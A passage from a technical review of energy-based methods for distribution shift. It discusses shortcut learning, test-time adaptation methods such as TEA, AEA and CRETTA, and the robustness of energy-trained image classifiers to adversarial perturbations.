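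These classifiers are also slow. With two classes and 100 noise samples per class, labelling one image takes 200 passes through the diffusion network, while a ResNet needs only one.

#### The matched experiment

On CivilComments, Li and colleagues also compared three objectives with the same architecture and number of parameters:

| Objective | Ordinary accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
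| p(y \| x) | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| p(x) and p(y \| x) | 91.7 | 35.4 |
| p(x \| y) | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The middle row is the most relevant to energy-based training because JEM also combines p(x) with p(y | x). The combination had no benefit here. Learning to model the text did not stop the network from using the shortcut to choose the label.

In theory, the last two objectives ask for nearly the same thing. By the rules of probability,

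log p(x) + log p(y | x) = log p(y) + log p(x | y)

so both sides describe the joint density of text and label. They differ in what a real network can get away with. In the middle row, the class marker came at the end of the text. The network could learn the text in full and then predict the marker from a single suspicious word. With the marker at the start, the network classifies by how well the whole text fits each class.

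A JEM falls between the two. Its training objective is split as in the middle row, but both parts are computed from the same logits, so learning the density has some effect on how the network classifies. The CivilComments result therefore can't rule out a benefit for JEMs, though it weakens the general argument that modelling the inputs must improve the features. Grathwohl and colleagues tried training a JEM on p(x | y) directly, but its accuracy was very poor even on ordinary images.

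Li and colleagues also measured the size of the gradients from individual comments during training. In the discriminative network, the gradients from comments that fit the shortcut soon almost vanished, while in the generative network they stayed large both for those comments and for comments that did not fit it. This is consistent with the shortcut argument, but it is weak evidence on its own. A generative model can always make a text a little more probable, so its gradients would persist even if it had learned nothing useful for classification.

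#### When the generative approach loses

A toy problem shows what the advantage depends on. Each example has a label y of −1 or +1 and three kinds of feature. The core feature is y plus random variation with standard deviation σ. The shortcut feature equals y in 90% of examples and −y in the rest. The remaining thousand or so features are pure noise.

Li and colleagues compared logistic regression, which is discriminative, with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a simple generative method that fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class. With σ = 0.15, the two had similar accuracy on ordinary data, but LDA did much better on examples where the shortcut is misleading. LDA gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands to do the same.

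LDA relies mainly on the core feature because it varies less within each class than the shortcut does. With plenty of data, LDA's weight for each feature here is the difference between the feature's two class averages divided by its variance within a class. The core feature has averages of −1 and +1 and a variance of 0.0225, so its weight is 2 / 0.0225, or about 89. The shortcut has averages of −0.8 and +0.8 and a variance of 0.36, so its weight is 1.6 / 0.36, or about 4.4.

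If σ rises to 0.6, the core feature's variance is also 0.36 and its weight drops to about 5.6, barely more than the shortcut's. LDA would then mislabel about 37% of the examples in which the shortcut points to the wrong class, even with unlimited data. In Li and colleagues' experiments at this setting, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data.

The generative method avoids a shortcut when the real signal is more consistent than the shortcut, but it can't guarantee that this is the case. In photographs, a car's shape may vary more between images than the colour of the road beneath it. Nobody can tell in advance how much the features that identify a car will vary, so it is hard to predict which real datasets will benefit.

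### Adding energy terms to a classifier

Other researchers have added energy terms to a classifier's training and measured its accuracy in new domains. For example, fine-tuning CLIP with ΔEnergy improved its accuracy modestly.

#### ERIS: sensor data from new people

Wu, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *ERIS*, classify recordings from motion and muscle sensors, for instance as walking or as a hand gesture. Here a domain is typically a person or group of people, and a classifier trained on some has to work on others. Their network produces one energy for each label and one for each training domain. For the labels, the main loss is

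E(correct label) + Σ max(0, m − E(wrong label))

with the sum over all wrong labels. If the margin m is 5, the correct label has an energy of 1 and two wrong labels have energies of 3 and 6, the loss is 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. The domain energies have a loss of the same form. A further term pushes the weights for labels and the weights for domains into separate directions, so that features of a particular person affect the label less. ERIS also includes adversarial training, which makes the features of different domains hard to tell apart and the predictions stable under small disturbances.

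This loss contrasts the labels of a single recording. It never contrasts real recordings with negative ones, so it doesn't teach the network what recordings normally look like. It is closer to the robot-steering example in LeCun and colleagues' tutorial than to a JEM. (Wu and colleagues also motivate the method by the physical energy of a signal, which is greater when an athlete runs than when an elderly person does. That is a different quantity from the learned energies.)

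Across 17 test domains in four datasets, ERIS averaged 75.47% accuracy. The next best of its 17 rivals, EOW-Softmax, is also energy-based and reached 73.42%. But the three other energy-based methods reached only 57 to 63%, less than the best methods without energies, so whether a method is energy-based evidently predicts little about its accuracy. On Opportunity, the largest dataset, ERIS reached 80.81%, and PatchTST, an ordinary network for time series, reached 80.59%. That comparison needs some caution because several of the Opportunity results for different methods have exactly the same average and spread, which suggests copying errors.

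Wu and colleagues also removed parts of ERIS and measured its average accuracy on UCIHAR, a dataset of everyday activities recorded by smartphone:

| Parts included | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Domain energies | 80.50 |
| Label energies | 81.81 |
| Both energies | 84.16 |
| Both energies, separated weights | 85.69 |
| Label energies, adversarial training | 85.33 |
| Both energies, adversarial training | 89.29 |
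| Everything | 91.51 |

Adding the domain energies raised accuracy on unseen people by 2.4 points without adversarial training and by 4.0 points with it. But the domain energies also add information about which person or group each training recording came from, and a standard domain classifier might use that information equally well. The two energies alone did worse than PatchTST, which reached 87.92% on the same dataset.

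No row replaces the energy losses with cross-entropy, so the table can't show what the energies contribute. The first row is also puzzling because the domain energies use no activity labels, yet the network classified the activity correctly 80.50% of the time. It must have been trained with another classification loss that the published objective leaves out.

Wu and colleagues applied their whole method to existing architectures. On UniMiB-SHAR, a dataset of daily activities and falls, accuracy rose 3.3% with one architecture compared with training the same network normally, but fell 1.9% with a convolutional network and 7.6% with a transformer. This comparison comes closest to changing only the training method, and it doesn't support a general advantage.

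#### An energy over tasks

*Secure Out-of-Distribution Task Generalization with Energy-Based Models* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applies energies to meta-learning, in which a system practises on many small tasks so it can learn a new one from a few examples. Each image task had five classes, with one labelled picture per class. The training tasks came from seven collections, including aircraft, birds and fungi, and the shifted tasks from five others, including traffic signs and handwritten digits.

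The system represents a task by five prototypes, each a list of features for one class, and gives a new picture the label of the nearest prototype. The researchers trained an energy function on these sets of prototypes by contrasting those from real training tasks with Langevin samples. This is full contrastive energy training, but applied to tasks rather than images.

For a new task, the system adjusts a small set of weights to minimise

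classification loss on the labelled pictures + max(0, E(prototypes) − m)

where m is the average energy over the training tasks. Five pictures are very easy to overfit, and the penalty keeps the prototypes close to ones that worked before.

The base method, TSA, is the same system without the penalty, so this is a fairly clean comparison. The penalty raised accuracy in all five new collections:

| New collection | TSA | With energy penalty |
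|---|---|---|
| MS COCO (everyday scenes) | 52.28 | 53.03 |
| Traffic signs | 57.40 | 58.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.16 | 50.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.25 | 62.77 |
| MNIST digits | 74.72 | 76.08 |
| Average | 59.16 | 60.15 |

Each figure has a reported uncertainty of around one point, so most of the individual gains could be due to chance, but it is encouraging that all five are in the same direction. Average accuracy on the familiar collections also rose, from 76.40% to 76.84%, so part of the benefit is unrelated to shift. The system learns from labelled pictures in each new collection, so this is not domain generalisation. Chen and colleagues add that some new tasks may be better off without the penalty, since it pulls them towards training tasks they don't resemble.

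They also tested the method on predicting how strongly drug molecules bind to their targets, using new tasks with molecules in a different size range. The energies detected these unfamiliar tasks almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.79 and an FPR95 of 1.40, but the predictions barely improved and were still close to useless. Their average squared correlation with the true values was 0.071, compared with 0.066 for the same base method without energies and 0.533 on the familiar tasks. The median was slightly lower than without energies, at 0.043 compared with 0.046.

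## Can lowering energy at test time recover lost accuracy?

As a set of images becomes more corrupted, a classifier's energies tend to rise and its accuracy tends to fall. Several researchers have therefore tried to restore accuracy by lowering the energies. This is a form of test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained model or its inputs using unlabelled test data.

Lowering energy is not enough to recover accuracy, since adding the same positive constant to every logit lowers the energy without changing any predictions. Accuracy improves only if the change that lowers an image's energy also moves its features towards the right class. One method changes the features of each test image and leaves the network fixed, while the others change a small part of the network.

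### Moving an image's features towards the training domains

Suppose a network has to classify paintings after training on photographs, cartoons and sketches. Xiao and colleagues give it one shared feature extractor, plus a classifier and an energy function for each of the three training domains. Each energy function is a small separate network that maps features to a number between 0 and 1. This number is not the energy score, which is computed from the logits.

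At test time, the system takes 20 Langevin steps to lower the photograph energy of a painting's features, then applies the photograph classifier. It repeats this with the cartoon and sketch energies and classifiers, starting from the original features each time, and averages the three predictions. Langevin steps usually turn noise into samples, but here they should make the painting's features more like a photograph's.

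The training procedure rehearses this with the domains it has. To train the photograph energy function, Xiao and colleagues take the features of cartoons and sketches and move them by Langevin steps on the photograph energy. The loss then has four parts:

1. Cross-entropy trains the classifier on labelled photographs.
2. A second term lowers the energy of real photographs.
3. A third term raises the energy of the moved cartoons and sketches.
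4. The last term changes where the Langevin steps lead, so that they end at features with low energy and the correct label.

The second and third parts are ordinary contrastive training, except that many of the chains start from other domains instead of noise.

A long chain of Langevin steps loses information about its starting point, so a painting of a giraffe could end up with the features of a photographed house. Xiao and colleagues therefore compute a second list of numbers, z, from the original features and keep it fixed during the steps. Both the energy function and the classifier receive z. During training, the network learns to predict, from a single image, the z it would compute from the average features of that image's class, so z should carry information about the class.

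The table shows accuracy in domains not used in training. Office-Home has 65 classes of everyday objects in four styles, DomainNet has 345 classes in six styles, and PHEME contains tweets about five news events, which the model sorts into rumours and non-rumours. The last column gives the best earlier method in the same comparison.

| Benchmark and network | No steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | Best earlier method |
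|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, ResNet-18 | 83.33 | 84.92 | 85.10 | 84.15 |
| PACS, ResNet-50 | 86.05 | 87.70 | 88.12 | 87.51 |
| Office-Home, ResNet-18 | 65.01 | 66.31 | 66.75 | 66.02 |
| Office-Home, ResNet-50 | 70.44 | 72.07 | 72.25 | 71.07 |
| DomainNet, ResNet-50 | 42.90 | 44.66 | 44.98 | 43.90 |
| PHEME, DistilBERT | 75.4 | 76.5 | 76.9 | 76.1 |

Twenty steps raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.8 points on every benchmark. The gain comes from the steps themselves, because the "no steps" column uses the same networks and also averages the predictions of several classifiers. The setup also qualifies as domain generalisation, since training uses no data from the new domain and the system handles each test image separately.

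The energy-lowering steps are not always the main source of improvement. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz reported 66.5% accuracy for ordinary training on Office-Home with a ResNet-50. Xiao and colleagues' network was already almost four points better before any steps, perhaps because of its training or because it averages several classifiers.

#### What the steps depend on

The steps helped more with the fixed list z than without it. On PACS paintings, they raised accuracy from 78.66% to 80.45% without z and from 79.79% to 82.28% with it. On photographs, accuracy fell from 94.73% to 94.59% without z and rose from 95.12% to 96.05% with it. But z can't replace the steps. A ResNet-18 that classified PACS images from z alone reached 82.46%, compared with 84.92% for the full method.

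On paintings, accuracy rose for about 80 steps and then declined, although the energy kept falling. Xiao and colleagues suspected that z, estimated from a single shifted image, doesn't preserve the class well enough. They tested this by computing z from the average features of the image's true class, which a real system could not know. Accuracy then levelled off after about 100 steps instead of declining. So lowering the energy helps only while something else preserves the class. The method also failed on some images with several objects or complex backgrounds, where z probably mixes information about more than one thing.

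Time is another reason to stop early. A test batch takes about 0.05 seconds without adaptation, 0.15 seconds with 20 steps and 0.3 seconds with 50. Training for 10,000 updates took 6.2 hours for an ordinary classifier, 7.9 hours with 20 steps and 14 hours with 100.

The method's main advantage over other kinds of test-time adaptation is that it needs only one image. Xiao and colleagues compared it with TENT, a 2021 method by Dequan Wang and colleagues that adjusts a network to make its predictions on test images more confident. On PACS, TENT's accuracy averaged 85.02% when it adapted to 128 images at a time, about the same as Xiao and colleagues' method. Its average fell to 79.81% with 16 images at a time and 51.60% with one.

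However, the method needs several training domains to learn from. Xiao and colleagues also trained it on undamaged CIFAR-10 images alone, making negative examples by adding random noise. The error on CIFAR-10-C was 21.5%, compared with 14.3% for TENT. Using four other kinds of damage to make the negative examples reduced the error to 17.0%, close to the 17.4% of AugMix, a data augmentation method without adaptation. The energy function evidently needs training on shifts that resemble the real one.

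### TEA: adapting the network instead

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *TEA*, start from an ordinary trained classifier and need neither its training data nor any change to its training. Their method, short for test-time energy adaptation, uses the energy score of the logits and performs contrastive training on the test data. For each batch of test images, it does the following:

1. Start a set of fake images from random noise.
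2. Take 20 Langevin steps on their pixels to lower their energy under the current network.
3. Compute the average energy of the test images minus that of the fakes, and update the network to reduce this difference.
4. Label the test images with the updated network.

The fakes stop the network from lowering the energy of every input. TEA updates only the scales and shifts in the network's normalisation layers, about 1% of its weights. In effect, it trains a JEM on the test images without labels, so the loss doesn't directly reward correct answers.

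Most of the networks in the experiments use batch normalisation, which rescales features using statistics from the training data. If fog raises a feature's average from 0.5 to 0.9, subtracting the old average leaves that feature 0.4 too high on average in foggy images. Recomputing the statistics on the test batch removes this excess without further training. This recomputation is the natural baseline for TEA, because a method that adapts normalisation layers can get the same benefit regardless of which loss it minimises.

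The table gives accuracy at the highest severity of damage. SHOT combines confident predictions with training on the network's own guessed labels.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.47 | 35.39 | 21.21 |
| New statistics only | 79.56 | 60.06 | 27.74 |
| TENT | 81.41 | 63.09 | 26.31 |
| SHOT | 74.77 | 56.53 | 29.14 |
| TEA | 83.34 | 65.10 | 31.67 |

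TEA had the highest accuracy on all three datasets, but most of its gain on the CIFAR sets has little to do with energy. On CIFAR-10-C, new statistics alone account for 23.1 of the 26.9 percentage points gained. TEA adds 3.8 points beyond the new statistics, and TENT adds 1.9. Yuan and colleagues report an average advantage of 4.7% over the best rival, a relative figure equal to about 2.2 percentage points.

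Adaptation can also lower accuracy on undamaged images. On TinyImageNet, accuracy fell from 63.19% to 45.04% with new statistics and to 51.65% with TEA. On CIFAR, TEA lowered accuracy by less than one point.

#### Results without batch statistics

A network with group normalisation is a better test of the energy loss. Group normalisation computes its statistics within each image, so there are no training averages to replace. Yuan and colleagues ran this test with a ResNet-50 and averaged accuracy over all five severities:

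| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 78.71 | 54.98 | 26.64 |
| TENT | 77.29 | 56.34 | 26.65 |
| SHOT | 81.98 | 58.31 | 29.11 |
| TEA | 83.05 | 59.67 | 30.41 |

Here the whole improvement, about four points on each dataset, comes from training on the test images. This is the best evidence that contrastive energy training on shifted data can correct mistakes. SHOT, which learns from the same images without using energies, gained 2.5 to 3.3 points, so the advantage of energy training over SHOT is just over one point.

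Yuan and colleagues also found that with each additional update, the energy of the test images fell and accuracy rose. The shifts with the largest drops in energy had the largest gains in accuracy. For very mild damage, such as a slight change in brightness, neither improved. These results fit the idea that lower energy causes the gains, but they don't prove it, because new statistics could lower energy and raise accuracy independently.

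Images generated by the adapted networks are a more direct sign that TEA learns what the test data look like. Yuan and colleagues adapted a digit classifier to digits rotated by 90 degrees. Its Langevin samples had no recognisable pattern before adaptation but looked like rotated digits afterwards.

#### Changes of medium

On PACS, Yuan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on a single domain and adapted it to each of the other three. The table gives average accuracy over those three.

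| Training domain | No adaptation | New statistics | TENT | TEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 21.93 | 23.52 | 24.78 | 27.64 |
| Paintings | 36.65 | 32.55 | 35.17 | 41.19 |
| Cartoons | 33.98 | 24.90 | 25.65 | 30.12 |
| Sketches | 23.62 | 20.16 | 20.14 | 24.69 |

Random guessing among seven classes would score about 14%, so all of these classifiers are poor. TEA improved three of the four but made the one trained on cartoons worse. That classifier's accuracy fell from 29.47% to 22.88% on sketches and from 42.69% to 36.05% on photographs.

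The new statistics seem to have caused the loss. They lowered the cartoon classifier's average by nine points, and TEA recovered about five of them. In every row, TEA scores four to nine points higher than new statistics alone. The energy update therefore helped each time, but the complete method still left the cartoon classifier less accurate than it was with no adaptation. A user without labels for the new domain would have no direct way to detect this.

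### AEA: the energy that entropy ignores

TENT works by lowering the entropy of the predictions, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one class has all the probability. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Energy Alignment for Accelerating Test-Time Adaptation*, rewrite the entropy in terms of energies. (This is a different group from the one that proposed the balanced energy loss.) With E(x, y) = −f_y(x), as before,

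entropy = Σ_y p(y | x) × E(x, y) − E(x)

Lowering the first term raises the logits, mostly those of the likely classes. Lowering the second term raises the overall energy E(x), which counteracts the first effect. Like cross-entropy, entropy depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it can't determine the energy level. *Rethinking Entropy in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) also finds that minimising entropy doesn't ensure lower energy, and recommends reducing both.

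Choi and colleagues' method, AEA, adds two terms to TENT's loss. One pulls energies down towards the level of the original training data. AEA has no access to that data, so it estimates the level from the test images with the lowest energies in each batch. If their average is Ê, the penalty for an image is

log(1 + exp(E(x) − Ê))

With Ê = −10, the penalty is 4.02 for an image at −6 and 0.69 for an image at −10. The other term concerns the relations between classes. Given an image of a cat, a network usually gives "dog" a higher logit than "truck". For each confident prediction, AEA moves the logits closer to the pattern that the predicted class's weight vector would produce.

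Both terms improved accuracy in Choi and colleagues' experiments. At the highest severity, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 76.0% with TENT's loss alone, 79.3% with the energy penalty added and 80.5% with both terms added. On CIFAR-100-C, the corresponding figures were 46.4%, 48.2% and 51.0%, so the term for the pattern of logits helped more there than the energy penalty. AEA was also more accurate in the first few batches, which is useful when conditions change quickly. It takes hardly any more computation than TENT because it generates no fake images.

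#### TENT and TEA in three papers

Other groups report less favourable results for TEA than its inventors did. The next table gives the accuracies of TENT and then TEA from three papers, including *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (Han, Yang and Kim, 2026). The results on damaged images are for the highest severity of damage, and the PACS figures are averages over the four training domains.

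| Test data | Yuan and colleagues | Choi and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 81.4 / 83.3 | 76.0 / 78.0 | 87.8 / 88.1 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 63.1 / 65.1 | 46.4 / 45.8 | 64.3 / 63.7 |
| TinyImageNet-C | 26.3 / 31.7 | 36.7 / 36.9 | 39.8 / 40.0 |
| PACS | 26.4 / 30.9 | – | 53.8 / 47.1 |
| ImageNet-C | – | – | 37.4 / 31.6 |

TEA beat TENT on CIFAR-10-C and TinyImageNet-C in all three papers, but by only about 0.2 and 0.1 points in Han and colleagues' tests. On CIFAR-100-C, TEA lost to TENT in both later papers. The networks and settings differ, and each later paper proposed its own method, so neither is a neutral replication. Similarly, AEA beat TENT by 2.3 to 4.6 points on the three damaged datasets in its own paper, but by less than half a point on each in Han and colleagues' tests.

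TEA's losses on PACS and ImageNet-C may be due to image size. Han and colleagues used PACS images of 224 × 224 pixels, while TEA's original test used 32 × 32. Twenty Langevin steps from noise are less likely to produce useful negative examples as images get larger. On ImageNet-C, TEA's accuracy and calibration got worse as it processed more batches, which Han and colleagues attribute to accumulating errors from the sampler.

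### CRETTA: a comparison that needs no samples

Han and colleagues replace the fakes with a small store of training images. Their method, CRETTA, also keeps a frozen copy of the original network. Write E_0 for the energy under the frozen copy and E for the energy under the network being adapted. For a test image x_t and a stored training image x_s, the loss is

−log σ(d), where d = β × { [E_0(x_t) − E(x_t)] − [E_0(x_s) − E(x_s)] }

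Here σ is the logistic function, σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), and β is a constant, set to 1 or 2. The first square bracket is how far the test image's energy has fallen since adaptation began, and the second is the same for the stored image. The loss is lower when the test image's energy falls further than the stored image's.

Suppose β is 1, the test image starts with an energy of −6, and the stored one starts with −10. If their energies fall by 1 and 0.2, to −7 and −10.2, then d is 0.8 and the loss drops from its starting value of 0.69 to 0.37. If both energies had fallen by 1, d would be 0 and the loss would stay at 0.69, so lowering every energy equally does not reduce the loss.

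The partition function, Z, cancels for the same reason. Each log-density in the derivation contains −log Z. The adapted and frozen networks have different Zs, but each network's Z is the same for both images, so subtracting one image's log-density from the other's under the same network removes it. The method therefore doesn't need Langevin samples to estimate the effect of Z. The loss has the same form as direct preference optimisation, a common way to train language models on pairs of better and worse answers.

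Unlike TEA, CRETTA needs stored images, which should resemble the training data but don't have to come from it. In the main experiments it stored 10% of the training set. Reducing this to 1% lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C only from 88.30% to 88.00%, and a single stored image gave 87.62%. Using CIFAR-100 images instead gave 88.20%. When Han and colleagues adapted a CIFAR-100 classifier using stored PACS sketches, accuracy fell from 64.52% to 63.74%.

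#### Accuracy, calibration and cost

Each cell in the next table gives accuracy and then expected calibration error, both averaged over all severities.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 88.82 / 5.45 | 64.11 / 11.73 | 43.16 / 13.46 | – |
| New statistics | 89.12 / 3.15 | 65.83 / 6.88 | 44.72 / 12.12 | – |
| TENT | 90.74 / 3.89 | 68.73 / 7.47 | 44.94 / 12.24 | 43.78 / 4.85 |
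| TEA | 90.67 / 2.68 | 67.93 / 6.33 | 45.08 / 12.24 | 38.72 / 7.21 |
| CRETTA | 91.01 / 2.88 | 69.05 / 6.82 | 45.75 / 11.85 | 43.54 / 2.69 |

The unadapted CIFAR-10 network was much stronger than the one in Yuan and colleagues' tests, so there was less accuracy to recover. CRETTA beat TENT by 0.3 to 0.8 points on three datasets and fell slightly behind on ImageNet-C. The differences look larger when measured by mean corruption error (mCE). On CIFAR-10-C, mCE was 88.11 for TEA, 86.83 for TENT and 84.40 for CRETTA, with the unadapted network at 100.

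The energy methods have a stronger case on calibration than on accuracy. On both CIFAR sets, TEA had the lowest calibration error, even though it was less accurate than TENT. On ImageNet-C, CRETTA's calibration error was just over half of TENT's, at almost the same accuracy. Choosing CRETTA over TENT therefore makes little difference if only the best label matters, but it may help more when someone acts on the network's confidence.

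On CIFAR-10-C, CRETTA took 527 billion arithmetic operations, about an eighth of TEA's 4,336 billion but about four times TENT's 133 billion. Its peak memory use was 2.7 GB, between TENT's 1.5 GB and TEA's 3.5 GB.

CRETTA also forgets less than TEA. Han and colleagues adapted a CIFAR-100 network to increasingly damaged images and then tested it on undamaged ones. TEA's accuracy fell from 73.88% to 69.25%, while CRETTA's rose from 73.97% to 75.70%. But both methods work poorly when a batch contains mostly a few classes, as might happen when a camera points at one scene for a while. In the most unbalanced test on CIFAR-100-C, CRETTA's accuracy was 48.33%, compared with 66.20% when the classes were well mixed. Recomputing the batch statistics without any training led to a similar drop, which suggests that they are responsible.

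#### Is the lower energy what helps?

Han and colleagues argue that lowering energy is safer than lowering entropy because it doesn't inflate confidence. Lowering the energy moves an image's features in the direction Σ_k p(k | x) × w_k, the average of the class weights w_k, weighted by the current probabilities. They point out that lowering entropy favours the classes that already have higher probabilities.

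But the weighted average favours those classes too. Suppose the weights for "car" and "truck" are perpendicular and have length 1, and the network assigns a photograph probabilities of 0.7 for "car" and 0.3 for "truck". A small step down in energy raises the car logit by 0.7 units and the truck logit by 0.3, so the probability of "car" rises even if the photograph shows a truck. In this example, an equally small step down in entropy widens the gap between the logits by 0.36 units, compared with 0.4 for energy.

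The experiments support this objection. When Han and colleagues removed the stored images from the loss and only lowered the energy of the test images, calibration error on CIFAR-100-C at the highest severity was 11.61%, worse than TENT's 8.93% and CRETTA's 7.99%. The average energy of the test images fell from −9.98 to −12.25 over 50 batches. When the loss included the stored images, the energy fell only to −10.19, and calibration improved over those batches.

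Good calibration comes from the contrast between test images and other images rather than from low energy itself. Reducing the energy ten times as much made the result worse. Removing the frozen network's terms from the loss lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100-C from 64.52% to 60.02%.

### Does adaptation spoil the detector?

A system that rejects inputs with high energy may stop working properly if adaptation lowers those energies. Lower energy is an improvement for a car in fog, which the detector should accept if the network can label it, but a problem for a bicycle in the same fog if the network has no bicycle class, because the detector should reject it. The TEA and CRETTA papers measure accuracy and calibration after adaptation but not outlier detection, so the adaptation losses are the best available guide to how detection would change.

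None of the losses distinguishes the foggy car from the foggy bicycle, because neither image has a label. TEA lowers the average energy of the whole batch, including any bicycles in it. AEA may be worse, because its energy penalty pushes hardest on the images with the highest energies. With Ê = −10, the push on an image with energy −5 is about twice as strong as on one with energy −10, even though the image at −5 is more likely to show something new.

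CRETTA would have a similar problem if its training were perfect. With β = 1, its loss is lowest when each image's energy has fallen by a constant plus the natural log of the ratio of the image's frequency in the test data to its frequency in the store. The energy of an image ten times as common in the test data would fall by 2.3 more than that of an image equally common in both. The energy of bicycles that appear regularly in the test data but never in the store would fall the most. In practice, CRETTA can adjust only the normalisation layers, so the effect should be much weaker.

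Test-time adaptation lowers the energy of unlabelled data from deployment, whereas WOODS raises it. WOODS caught nearly all the outliers but damaged accuracy on shifted images of known classes. Test-time adaptation may instead improve accuracy on shifted images but make outliers harder to detect, although the formulas don't show how much detection would worsen. New classes can also harm the adaptation. In 2023 Taesik Gong and colleagues found that earlier adaptation methods performed worse when the test data included unfamiliar objects or noise, because the methods adapted to those as well.

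A developer can avoid much of the risk by computing the detection score with the original network and the labels with the adapted one. CRETTA already stores the original network. Xiao and colleagues' method never changes the network, so the system only has to compute the score before it moves the features, because afterward a bicycle's features may resemble a car's and have a low energy. However, the original detector will still reject many shifted images that the adapted network could now label correctly. Any detector that uses the adapted network needs a new threshold whenever the energies drift, as they did by more than two units in Han and colleagues' test without stored images.

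### Using energy to decide what to label

If a developer can label a few images from the new domain, energy can help choose which ones. In 2022 Binhui Xie and colleagues proposed a method for active domain adaptation that repeatedly selects images for labelling and trains the network on them. It first selects the unlabelled images with the highest energies, which are likely to be the least like the original training data. From those, it chooses the images whose two largest logits are closest together. An image with top logits of 5.0 and 4.8 would be chosen before one with 5.0 and −3.0, because the network scores its two most likely classes almost equally.

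The method also lowers the energies of the remaining unlabelled images when those energies exceed the average for the original training data. This is safer than in TEA or AEA because the new labels can correct the network when it becomes confident in a wrong class. The labels can also reveal that some of the high-energy images show bicycles.

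## How do energy-trained classifiers fare against deliberately altered inputs?

An opponent can choose the shift that harms a given classifier most, whereas a natural shift such as fog isn't aimed at any particular classifier. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that makes a classifier give the wrong label but is too small to alter what the input shows. Adversarial training searches for such changes to the training images and teaches the classifier to label the altered images correctly.

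Researchers limit the size of the change in one of two ways. A per-pixel limit caps the change to each pixel value, often at 8 of 255 brightness levels. A total limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For CIFAR-10 images with values scaled from 0 to 1, a common total limit is 0.5, enough to change each of the 3,072 values by 2.3 levels. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack, so it depends on the limit and the attack.

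### The link with energy training

Grathwohl and colleagues noted that adversarial training closely resembles energy training. Both methods use gradients with respect to the pixels to find inputs that the network handles badly, then correct the network on them. The main difference is that JEM's Langevin chains start from noise or old samples and can move any distance, whereas an adversarial search starts from a real image, stays close to it and keeps that image's label.

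Cross-entropy loss is E(x, y) − E(x), the energy of the correct label minus the overall energy, so an attack can increase the loss by raising the first, lowering the second, or both. Suppose a cat photograph has logits of 6 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", and an attack changes them to 5 and 12. The loss rises from 0.13 to 7.0, while the overall energy falls from −6.1 to −12.0. An energy detector would therefore score the altered photograph as more in-distribution than the original.

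Adversarial training then does the opposite, lowering the energy of the correct label and raising the overall energy of the altered image, so the altered images act partly as negative examples. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* (2022) builds on this connection to develop a common framework for adversarial training and sampling, and uses it to explain why adversarially trained classifiers can generate images.

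Like ordinary training, however, adversarial training alone does not determine the overall energy level.

### What attacks do to the energy

*Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2024) compared the energies of CIFAR-10 test images before and after nine kinds of attack on an ordinary classifier. Attacks that simply raised the loss mostly pushed energies far below those of the original images, as Beadini and Masi (2022) had reported. An attack that aimed for a particular wrong label raised energies. Several attacks on the gaps between logits left the distribution of energies almost unchanged. Energy thresholds therefore cannot catch all of these attacks, even if they reject unusually low energies as well as unusually high ones.

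*Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacked images as having high energy, but its plots show E(x, y), the energy of an image paired with its label. This is compatible with a fall in the image's overall energy, as in the cat example, where E(x, y) rises from −6 to −5.

The average energy gap between each image and its attacked version was 10.18 for an ordinary classifier, 5.93 for JEM, 2.66 for SADA-JEM and 1.46 after adversarial training. Robust accuracy rose as the gap shrank, from 0.06% to 7.28%, 43.64% and 55.08%. This pattern doesn't prove that closing the gap makes a classifier robust, because dividing every logit by ten would also shrink the gap tenfold without correcting any labels.

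Mirza and colleagues tracked the gap between the energies of training images and their attacked versions during adversarial training. The gap stayed small for most of the run, then widened sharply late in training, just as the error on attacked test images began to rise. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its attacked version, kept the gap small and overfitted less.

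One method weights each image's loss by 1 / log(1 + exp(|E(x)|)). An image with an energy of −1 gets a weight of 0.76, and one with an energy of −10 gets 0.10, so training concentrates on images less familiar to the network. The version with the best robust accuracy beat TRADES by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 (49.75% against 49.46%) and by 1.3 on CIFAR-100 (25.63% against 24.29%). Energy is evidently a useful diagnostic here, but weighting the loss by it adds little robustness.

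### JEM's robustness

The first claims of robustness concerned energy-based models with no adversarial training. In *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models*, a CIFAR-10 model outperformed an adversarially trained network when the attack could change each pixel by more than 13 levels. But the model labelled only 49.6% of unaltered images correctly, and the attack did not account for the sampling steps the model applied to each image before classifying it. When Grathwohl and colleagues repeated the test with an attack that did, the model outperformed their adversarially trained network only above 18 levels.

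JEM was a more useful test because its accuracy on unaltered images was 92.9%. Grathwohl and colleagues found it considerably more robust than an ordinary classifier under both kinds of perturbation limit, but less robust than adversarially trained networks at many perturbation sizes. Running up to ten sampling steps on an image before classifying it improved robustness further, apparently by making altered images more like the training images. The attacks required so much computation that the researchers tested them on only 300 images.

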